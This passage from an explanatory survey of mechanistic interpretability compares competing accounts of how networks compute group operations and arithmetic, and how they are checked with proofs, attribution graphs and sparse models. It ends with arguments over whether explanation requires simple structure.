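Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use these matrices to combine members of any finite group. Write ρ(a) for the matrix that represents a. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each answer c the score

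trace(ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹),

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. It is largest when c = ab. For rotations, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the earlier mechanism is a special case. In the standard representation of S₅, it is the number of objects left in place minus one. The right answer scores 4 and a wrong one at most 2, since no rearrangement moves just one object.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main S₅ network, the traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The embeddings used 17 of 120 possible dimensions, the number these two representations need (1 for sign and 16 for standard). Removing the part of the MLP's activations that matched ρ(ab) for the standard representation raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. They found the same pattern in networks trained on six other groups.

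But different starting weights led to different representations. Over 50 runs on S₅, the sign and standard representations were the most common, others appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that networks share a general method but not its details. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for some of this randomness. If initialization is symmetric across the non-trivial irreducible representations and training preserves that symmetry, the network is equally likely to learn each one. The uneven counts for S₅ suggest that the symmetry doesn't hold there.

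### Representations or cosets?

The weakest part of this explanation was the multiplication. Only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons tied to the standard representation came from ρ(ab), and most of the rest came from ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the S₅ experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to cosets.

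Their mechanism can be described using two shuffles. The first moves the object in place 5 to some place j, and the second moves the object in some place i to place 1. The combined shuffle therefore moves the object from place 5 to place 1 exactly when i = j. (All the shuffles that do this form a coset.) A neuron can check whether i = j by assigning the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 to 5, then subtracting the value for j from the value for i. The result is zero only if the places match. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so a second neuron computes the opposite difference, and both output zero only when there is a match. Checking all 25 pairs of starting and finishing places identifies the combined shuffle completely.

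The two research teams studied the same kind of network on the same task but described different algorithms. Stander and colleagues took this as a warning that it is hard to be confident of an interpretation, even in such a simple setting.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure that both studies had missed. The representation matrices rearrange a finite set of vectors that the network has learned. For the standard representation of S₅, there are five of them, b₁ to b₅, evenly spaced in four dimensions. The network has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs (or several that act as one). Its activation and its weight to answer c are

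activation = ReLU(b_i·ρ(x)v − v·ρ(y)b_j) and weight = −b_i·ρ(c)b_j,

where x and y are the inputs, and v is a vector that all 25 neurons share.

This explanation includes both earlier ones. The vector v assigns a number to each of the five vectors, like the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 above. The neuron computes the difference between two of these numbers, as Stander and colleagues described. The weights to the answers come from the matrix ρ(c), as Chughtai and colleagues described.

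We can check this with those five values. If the vectors have length 1, the product of any one with itself is 1 and the product of any two different ones is −1/4. The activations of all 25 neurons add up to 40. For the right answer, the pairs whose product is 1 are exactly those whose neuron is inactive, so every active neuron has a weight of +1/4 and the score is 40 × 1/4 = 10. For a wrong answer, at least one active neuron has a weight of −1 instead. Its activation is at least 2, so every wrong answer scores at least 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 less than the right one.

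The network compares positions and uses its weights for the rest of the computation, so it never has to multiply two full matrices. Chughtai and colleagues had identified the right representations but not this operation. Stander and colleagues had found the comparison, though they did not see how the vectors organised it.

### Testing an explanation with a proof

Wu and colleagues compared these explanations with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and co-workers. The idea is that if we understand a network, it should take less work to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 95% of inputs".

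We can always get such a bound without understanding the network. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation, while a bound of 0% is true of any network and takes none. A good explanation should give a bound close to the true accuracy with less computation than running every input. The program that computes the bound can't assume that the explanation is true, so a bad explanation can make the bound weak but not false.

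The S₅ task has 120 × 120 = 14,400 inputs, each with 120 scores, or about 1.7 million scores. The proof by Wu and colleagues uses the explanation to build an idealised network from the real one's weights. In the idealised network, the score for answer c depends only on the combination x⁻¹cy⁻¹. The gap between the right answer's score and the next highest is therefore the same for every input, and 120 scores are enough to find it. The proof must also bound how far the real network's scores differ from the idealised ones. If no score differs by more than ε, the right answer still scores highest as long as the gap is more than 2ε. With the gap of 2.5 calculated above, the proof would work if every score's error were below 1.25.

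For S₅, this proof ran three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful bound with less computation than brute force when they used only the earlier explanations. This supports their account over the other two for that 45%. For the remaining 55%, the explanation may be wrong or incomplete, or it may be right and the method for bounding errors too crude.

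Such crudeness is a serious obstacle in general. Gross and co-workers studied small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. They found that greater understanding gave shorter proofs, and that the tightness of the bound could be used to grade an explanation. They also found that unstructured errors build up, because trained weights deviate slightly from the idealised pattern and a proof must allow for the worst way these deviations could combine.

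Suppose a unit adds up 100 inputs, each with an error of 0.01 that is as likely to be positive as negative. Most of the errors cancel, so the total error is typically about 0.1, but the proof has to allow for the worst case of 1.0. If three layers in a row each make the bound ten times too large and these factors multiply, the final bound is a thousand times too large. The proof may then show almost nothing, even if the network works perfectly. Gross and co-workers suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case, which would weaken what the test establishes.

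Proofs have also advanced on modular addition. According to Wu and colleagues, the numerical-integration account of the MLP makes it possible to bound the network's error in linear time. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the proof method can be applied to causal explanations found in any other way, and that it favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. It should also expose the contrived alignment maps that defeat interchange interventions. A lookup table with an entry for every pair of inputs wouldn't shorten a proof. But two different explanations might both shorten one, so a successful proof doesn't show that an explanation is the only one.

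*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses general-purpose verification software to prove that a circuit behaves as claimed over a continuous range of inputs or patches, even if the algorithm is unknown. Current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, so this method too is limited to small networks.

### What the algebra supplied

Algebra supplied the encoding for modular addition. Waves are the natural coordinates for numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, so Nanda and colleagues could use a Fourier transform, and five frequencies stood out. When researchers applied the same transform to networks that had learned to multiply modulo p, they found a dense mixture of frequencies, which shows how much the analysis depends on choosing the right coordinates. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) argues that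 exact analysis is difficult for such operations because not all of them have known analytical algorithms, and it tracks statistical signs of progress instead.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the apparent complexity to the choice of transform. For a prime p, every nonzero remainder is a power of some fixed number g, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. With p = 5 and g = 2, the powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ leave remainders of 1, 2, 4 and 3. To multiply 3 by 4, we add their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. Exponents repeat every four steps, so 5 is equivalent to 1, and the answer is 2¹ = 2. When the numbers are reordered by exponent, the same weights show a sparse set of frequencies in the embedding, and the neurons group neatly by frequency. The network was doing modular addition on the exponents.

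The algebra of S₅ gave researchers a useful but risky hypothesis. Any function on a group can be split into parts that belong to the group's irreducible representations, so finding such parts in a network is expected. The informative finding was that so few of them were enough. Knowing the correct representations still didn't show how the neurons combined them, so researchers had to look at the individual neurons' values.

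In the proofs, the algebra provided a symmetry that cut the number of scores to check in the idealised S₅ network from 1.7 million to 120. The whole proof was still only three times faster than brute force, presumably because the real weights don't obey the symmetry exactly and the proof must account for the difference. Gross and co-workers found that understanding a network also reduced the work of proof when its task was to pick the largest number in a list, which is not a group operation.

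## Language models, where no algebra is given in advance

Group theory guided the work on modular addition, but researchers have no comparable theory for most of what language models do. For example, no theorem describes how to finish a rhyme, so researchers have to discover the variables and the rules that connect them at the same time. Ordinary arithmetic falls in between, because we know every right answer, but a model that learned to add from general text could be using any of several methods. Three research teams that studied similar models described the method differently.

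### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines the addition of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three models with six to eight billion parameters. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums right, respectively. All three models represent each number in this range as a single token, so they don't receive its digits separately.

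A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for different numbers showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Another part of the activations grew roughly in step with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100 and described the encoding of a number a as a weighted mixture of nine quantities:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With a single period, these quantities trace a helix, which circles around a straight line as the number increases. The numbers 6, 36 and 96 share a point on the circle with period 10, while the circle with period 100 and the position along the line indicate rough size.

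To test whether GPT-J uses this encoding, they took a prompt with a different first number and replaced the activations at that number with the helix's version of a. They then measured how much the logit of the right answer for a rose. For comparison, they inserted the actual activations, a summary that keeps the nine directions along which activations vary most, and a polynomial with the same number of terms. These are the results for the best layer on four of the six tasks they tried:

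| Task | Actual activations | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the actual activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. The original helix did worse on division and multiplication, where GPT-J probably uses information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

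Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by the Clock, the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had described in a one-layer transformer. In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helices that represent a and b to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn that into an answer. With all but about 1% of its neurons mean-ablated, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. Replacing the remaining neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserved roughly 75% of their performance.

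But they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that it uses the usual trigonometric identities, because its inputs and outputs are the right kinds of quantity. In small networks, such evidence had already turned out to be compatible with more than one way of doing the multiplication.

### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and concluded that they don't do arithmetic with a single algorithm. In their example, 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron makes a small contribution, and the model answers 158 because the combined contributions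 give that number the highest logit.

They used activation patching to find a circuit for each of the four basic operations. The circuits' faithfulness averaged 0.96, measured by the right answer's logit on prompts the model gets right. Within each circuit, 200 neurons (about 1.5%) per middle and late layer were enough. A program compared the prompts that most activate each neuron with the prompts that fit a given pattern, and labelled the neuron a heuristic if the overlap exceeded 60%. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 neurons received this label.

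A label based on overlap could be accidental, so the ablations are stronger evidence. Removing all the neurons for one kind of heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts that heuristic should help with, and usually by less on other prompts. Removing neurons from all the heuristics that apply to a prompt lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number from heuristics that don't apply.

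These two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 6 can be described as a heuristic, as in one account, or as a wave of period 10, as in the other. If a neuron responds to a range of results, its response forms a broad bump, which a few low-frequency waves can approximate. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B and found that a small share of the neurons did most of the computation.

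The Clock and heuristics accounts differ on whether the model ever represents the sum as a variable. In the Clock account, the middle layers produce an encoding of a + b that all later computation uses. If the heuristics are independent, each can affect the output directly, without such a variable. An experimenter can test this by copying the supposed encoding of the sum from one problem into a different kind of problem.

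### Adding months in base ten

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B with questions like "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, the same way it solves an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 into February. It does not rotate around the circle of months, even though the months form a cycle of twelve and the model's encoding of them is circular.

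Feucht and colleagues used DAS to look for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer at the last token of the prompt. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap either input with an IIA above 95%. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and the IIA for the answer reached 100%. Separate searches for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition led to the same layer. But the circular encoding of the answer didn't appear at that token until layers 22 to 25.

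The transfer experiments are the best evidence that the variable in layer 18 is a sum. If it is, copying it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should produce February. Such transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months the success rate was close to the model's normal accuracy. Copying in the other direction, from a question about months into an ordinary sum, gave the predicted number over 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high (114 instead of 14) as correct. The model never answered such a sum with a month. Month questions whose sums are 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but copying from them into ordinary sums produced 3 and 15, so layer 18 distinguishes them.

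They then traced the addition to 28 neurons, 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. When they kept these neurons and set the layer's other MLP neurons to zero, accuracy was 86%. Both experiments left the other layers intact, so the results measure how well the 28 neurons explain one step, not how much of the whole computation those neurons cover.

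The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When the model adds 18 and 4, the group with period 5 produces the angle for 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The group with period 20 also produces the angle for 2 on its own circle, because 22 divided by 20 leaves 2. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

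Each neuron in a Llama MLP multiplies two values that it computes from its input. For questions about months, days and hours, in about 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depends on the starting point and the other on the amount to add. These neurons could plausibly perform the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find in GPT-J, whose neurons each compute only one such value. This also fits both earlier accounts, because individual neurons look like heuristics and together they compute a variable that several tasks share.

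Feucht and colleagues don't explain how the model gets from 14 to February. When they tried to change the sum by adjusting only the waves, they had to make the waves ten times larger than normal, which suggests that the model also uses other information. Their account covers only how one model adds small numbers across several tasks.

This case also shows that algebraic regularity can mislead. The task had the structure of a group and the model's encoding had the matching shape, but the model used a different calculation. Someone who started from the task's algebra would have looked for a circle of twelve in layer 18 and not found one.

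### Tracing a single prompt

The arithmetic studies began with a guess about the important variables, such as the two numbers and their sum. Attribution graphs are an attempt to discover the variables from the model itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. It works as follows:

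1. Train a replacement for the model's MLPs, made of artificial units called features. A penalty during training keeps most features inactive on any given input, because features that are rarely active are often easier to recognise as concepts. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Choose one prompt and run the original model on it. Keep its attention patterns fixed, and add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt.
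3. Draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow is the activation of the node it leaves, multiplied by a weight. If two features with activations of 2 and 3 feed a third through weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the arrows have strengths of 1 and −0.6, and the third feature's total input is 0.4.
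4. Prune the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
6. Change a group of features in the original model, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

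The corrections guarantee exact agreement in the second step, so this agreement is not evidence for the explanation. Without the corrections, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded very predictable text. The largest replacement for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

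Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues offer as representative, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt. The second figure is lower because a single error node breaks the whole path.

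For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has two main routes. One computes the answer's last digit, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9, and the other estimates that the answer is around 92. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91.

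The graph also contains features that act like entries in an addition table, such as one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Something like this is needed because a feature can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step if it only adds an amount that depends on the first number to an amount that depends on the second, and is active when the total is above zero. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same value as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four amounts are involved. If it is active for both sums that make 5, it must also be active for at least one of the others. This argument doesn't apply to a neuron that multiplies two readings, like those in Llama, so the number of steps in a graph may partly reflect how the researchers built the features.

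Ameisen and colleagues think their account broadly agrees with Nikankin and colleagues' bag of heuristics and complements the helix. They found features that respond to a number's magnitude or last digit, and some that waves don't describe well, such as features for numbers that begin with 95. They mainly add to the bag of heuristics by showing how the heuristics connect, with simple ones feeding more precise ones.

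### What the graphs found in Haiku

The best-known examples come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". The graph has a route from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate variable for the state. But the graph also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step mechanism isn't the only one.

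In another prompt, Haiku had to write a line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Swapping them for a feature for "green" changed the likely final word, but only if the researchers did so at the line break. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked the relevant features.

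Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a subjective judgement and doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the graphs explain. They chose their published examples from the successful cases, and they say that even there the explanation captures only a small fraction of the mechanism. Each graph explains the model's response to one prompt, though the same features sometimes appear in many graphs. For example, the features for addition were also active in quite different contexts where the model had to add.

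The method's most serious limitation is probably that it fixes the attention patterns. If a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that the answer "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Similarly, a graph of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 wouldn't explain how the model chooses between Mary and John, because the circuit's S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where other heads attend.

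Making a graph simpler can also make it less accurate. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a version with separate features for each layer showed a path of seven Copenhagen features. The standard version merged them into features in the first layer, which is much easier to read. But the version with separate features also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers. If the original model does this too, the simpler graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

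Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. When they perturbed the replacement model and the original model in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged in later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains of steps.

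Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making the graphs on popular models with public weights, so other researchers can now repeat this work. Artificial features may not always be necessary. Feucht and colleagues found their mechanism in 28 ordinary neurons, and they cite a November 2025 paper by Aryaman Arora and co-workers that argues for sparse circuits made of neurons.

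### Making the network itself simpler

If ordinary trained networks are too tangled to read, engineers could train networks with fewer connections. In an ordinary layer, almost every unit receives a signal from every unit in the previous layer, so even a small mechanism can involve thousands of connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers pruned these models and ordinary ones down to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller on average.

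The models in this comparison were about equally good at predicting text, so the sparse ones didn't have smaller circuits because they were worse overall. Ablating a sparse model's circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired the model's performance, which suggests that the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. As in GPT-2, more accurate circuits needed more connections.

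A circuit for one task doesn't show what its weights do in other tasks, since the same weight can be part of many circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore examines single weights, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually. It tests a sparse model trained on code and a pair of models trained on simple stories, one sparse and one dense, with the ordinary model Pythia-70m as a control.

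Sparsity reduces capability, since a network with few nonzero weights has fewer ways to fit its training data. The 2026 paper reports only that such models retain some ability to model language. The 16-fold figure doesn't include this loss, because it comes from comparing models with matched performance.

Finding a simple circuit in a specially trained network also doesn't show how an existing network does the same task. Gao and colleagues try to connect the two with bridges, which are linear maps between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. They train the sparse model and the bridges together so that the computation can switch between the two networks at various layers and still predict text well. A researcher could then look for a variable in the sparse network and try changing it in the dense one. But a bridge is an alignment map, so it needs the same controls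 against spurious effects as any other.

Parameter decomposition leaves the trained network unchanged and splits its weights into simpler components. The components should add up to the original weights, and any one input should need only a few of them. The hand-built shape network shows how this might work. Its first layer computes the differences within each pair, so we can write the layer's weights as the sum of two components, one for each pair. If the first pair matches, its component contributes nothing, so we can delete it for that input without changing the answer. Each component corresponds to one comparison in the high-level model.

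In a language model, nobody knows the components beforehand, so a program has to search for them among millions of weights or more. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) uses a sparse decomposition to extract circuits more efficiently. If the components add up exactly to the weights, no part of the network is left over as an error node. But there may still be too many components for anyone to understand, and several different sets may fit, since a matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways.

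### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

The arithmetic studies add to Jing Huang and co-workers' evidence on whether an explanation can predict what a model will do in cases the researchers haven't examined. Mechanisms found in one setting predicted the effects of interventions in another. Feucht and colleagues found the waves for sums using only ordinary addition, then used them to change answers about months, weekdays and hours. The 28 neurons also mattered for prompts worded differently from those used to find them.

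The idea that Llama first adds and then converts the sum to a month also helps to explain its mistakes. Within a single cycle, it answered 82% of the questions about months correctly, and most of its errors occurred when the answer passed the end of the year, where the conversion should be hardest. The researchers also took questions the model had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October" (where the sum is 30), and copied the supposed sum into ordinary addition prompts. The model then gave the correct sum 63% of the time, so in those cases it had evidently added correctly and gone wrong afterwards. Llama is also surprisingly bad at explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, which would be odd if it used modular arithmetic to answer questions about dates.

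The heuristics were less successful at predicting when the model would make mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail on prompts where too few heuristics applied, but in a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more relevant neurons on average. The neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly higher on average when the model succeeded, but such a small difference is a weak basis for predicting any particular answer. Knowing which neurons contribute to an answer may not be enough to predict when their combined contribution will be too small to produce the right one.

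None of the arithmetic explanations is likely to apply to every language model. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B receives each digit as a separate token, so it must do something extra to combine them. Even within Llama, Feucht and colleagues didn't test questions that count backwards, such as "what month is four months before July?", so their explanation doesn't yet establish whether the model subtracts with the same 28 neurons or different ones.

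## Whether explanation requires simple structure

The claim that explaining a network requires simple structure can mean three things. It may mean that without such structure no causal explanation exists, that evidence can't favour one explanation over another, or that people could not understand an explanation or have the resources to produce one. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

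### Causal explanations of complicated systems

The trace of a network is a causal explanation, though it may not be short, linear or algebraic. A high-level model must also match the network under corresponding interventions. Lorenz and Tull (2026) state this condition in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine.

The condition has the same form as the equation for an exact transformation, but it covers any query, which is their term for a question we can put to a model. Here too, τ turns low-level values into high-level ones. If Q_L and Q_H are matching queries on the network and on the high-level model, then for every low-level value x an abstraction must satisfy

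τ(Q_L(x)) = Q_H(τ(x)).

Lorenz and Tull show that exact transformation, constructive abstraction and abstraction based on interchange interventions are all special cases of this law.

The law does not limit the size of the high-level model. If that model is the network itself and τ changes nothing, the two sides of the law are identical, whether the network has thirteen variables or a billion. A tiny model fails if it gets a single query wrong. The law also applies to quantum circuits, and the paper takes first steps towards explaining them in classical causal terms.

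Abstractions do have to compose. If a ten-variable model is an abstraction of the network, and a three-variable model is an abstraction of the ten-variable one, then the three-variable model is also an abstraction of the network, because we can apply the two translations in turn. Like the laws that interventions obey, this rule describes how operations combine, and it applies to any number of them.

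Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter relation, in which each rule of the high-level model must individually match a piece of the network. In the hand-built shape network, the rule for C would have to match the second hidden layer together with the output unit. They match for every pair of values of h₁ and h₂ that some input produces, but not when both are forced to 1. Even this relation does not limit the number of pieces.

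Philosophers have proposed another requirement that is easy to confuse with simplicity. James Woodward, who calls it modularity, holds that a set of equations describes a system's causes correctly only if an intervention could, in principle, disrupt each equation without disturbing the rest. In the equality circuit, for example, we can override the rule for B₂ while the rules for B₁ and C still hold.

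Nancy Cartwright objects that many real systems are not modular. One of her examples is a carburettor, which mixes fuel and air for an engine. The shape of its chamber affects several relationships that an engineer would write as separate equations, so changing one relationship changes others. Engineers design it this way because giving each relationship its own part would waste space and material. If she is right, a system can have a good causal explanation even though nobody can alter its relationships one at a time.

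A neural network's weights are like the carburettor's chamber, in that changing one changes many relationships at once, because a transformer applies the same weights at every token. An experimenter can, however, overwrite one activation and compute all the others by their usual rules, so the trace of activations is always modular in Woodward's sense. This holds even in self-repair, where ablating the Name Movers in GPT-2 small makes other heads behave differently. Those heads follow the same rules as before but receive different inputs. A circuit diagram is wrong if it omits the connection between the Name Movers and those heads.

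Modularity also depends little on length. We can change one row of a 10,000-row lookup table without touching the other rows, so a long explanation can be perfectly modular.

A short explanation can be available when a system is nearly decomposable, meaning that its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. Herbert Simon described such systems in a 1962 essay. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms, each of which is divided into poorly insulated cubicles. If there are ten rooms with ten cubicles each, every room soon reaches a nearly uniform temperature. From then on, ten temperatures, one for each room, predict the slow exchange of heat between rooms about as well as a hundred would. Simon suspected that important systems without this structure, if any exist, might largely escape our understanding.

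However, a system can have a small model without being nearly decomposable. Every atom in a crystal is tightly bound to its neighbours, but a few equations describe the vibrations because the same pattern repeats throughout. The network trained on modular addition is more like the crystal. Its neurons all contribute to the same answers, and its explanation is short because their activations follow the same few waves.

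### Using simplicity to choose between explanations

An unrestricted alignment map can match any suitable algorithm to any network that solves the task, so researchers need some restriction before they can test anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that no interpretation method is free of theory. Someone who trains a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are rarely active and are encoded linearly, even if they don't say so. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that no general procedure could find the best explanation of every model for every purpose. This is a good argument for making assumptions explicit, but those assumptions needn't include simplicity, as the example of gender and English verbs showed.

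Simplicity might still help us choose among explanations that pass the tests. *Evaluating Explanations* counts it among the explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Others include accuracy, success on new data and the ability to unify different observations. The paper also recommends explanations that are hard to vary. An explanation has this virtue if no small edit would increase

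log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation.

If we measure both terms in bits, an exception that takes ten bits to state is worth adding only if it makes the data at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times more probable. This discourages researchers from rescuing a failed explanation with one special case after another.

Whether an explanation is simple depends on how we measure simplicity. *Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. For the shape task with ten shapes, the lookup table has 10,000 rows, so it is far from simple if we count rows. But a program of a few lines can print the whole table, so the table is simple by the last measure.

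Even the number of entities in a circuit depends on what we count as one entity. The two circuits for XOR have three gates each if we treat "A and not B" as a single gate. If NOT is a separate gate, Circuit I has four gates and Circuit II has five. Someone who prefers the smaller circuit would then choose Circuit I, although nothing about the network has changed.

Whether the simpler mechanism is more likely to be the real one depends on what training tends to produce. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports a widespread belief that training favours simple functions. But researchers have characterised this bias precisely only in very specific settings, and nobody knows which notion of complexity, if any, networks minimise in general. Even knowing which functions training favours would not tell us which of the two XOR circuits is more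 likely, because both compute the same function.

Preferring the simpler mechanism therefore assumes that training tends to produce simple mechanisms, which can be wrong. While the modular-addition transformer was still memorising, it answered the training pairs correctly. Someone who saw only those answers and chose the shortest algorithm that fit them would have wrongly concluded that the transformer was doing modular addition.

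### Compression as a standard

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a more precise way to compare explanations. They start from minimum description length, the principle behind the sum that Voita and Titov used for probes. They measure an explanation's complexity by its length, and its unfaithfulness by the length of the corrections it needs. Because a network's behaviour can be measured without noise, they don't have to trade complexity off against unfaithfulness. The researcher sets the largest acceptable error and looks for the shortest explanation within that limit.

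They also require explanations to be compositional, so that explanations of the parts combine into an explanation of the whole. They draw a network as a diagram of components, shown as boxes joined by wires. The explanation must contain enough detail for someone to reconstruct each component within the permitted error, because labelling every box "a mathematical function" would be compositional but explain nothing. Exact reconstructions of the components give an exact reconstruction of the whole network, but small errors may add up across layers, as they do in proofs about networks.

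The length of an explanation depends partly on who receives it, so Gauderis and colleagues split an upper bound on that length into two parts. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to write down the diagram and the numbers inside its boxes. Interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed to say what the boxes mean in terms the recipient understands.

The paper illustrates the first measure with a small linear classifier that receives 64 numbers about an animal and outputs two scores for its kind and two for its colour. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16.

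| Description of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix from all inputs to all scores | 3 | 256 | 2,096 bits |
| A shared step whose result goes to both an animal part and a colour part | 10 | 208 | 1,824 bits |
| The same, but the colour part reads only its own 32 inputs | 9 | 200 | 1,744 bits |

The shorter of the last two descriptions leaves out one wire and eight weights, which saves 16 + 64 = 80 bits. We can leave those weights out only if they have no appreciable effect on the answers. If so, the shorter description is also more informative, because it shows that the colour scores don't depend on the step that helps to identify the animal. By Gauderis and colleagues' criterion, it is the better explanation as long as saying what its parts mean takes at most 80 extra bits, and here it should take none.

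The ranking also depends on the code's constants. If each box or wire took more than about 75 bits to describe, the single matrix would have the shortest description of the three. Gauderis and colleagues call their code naive and say that the constants matter less than the direction of the comparison, but a large enough change in the constants would reverse that direction.

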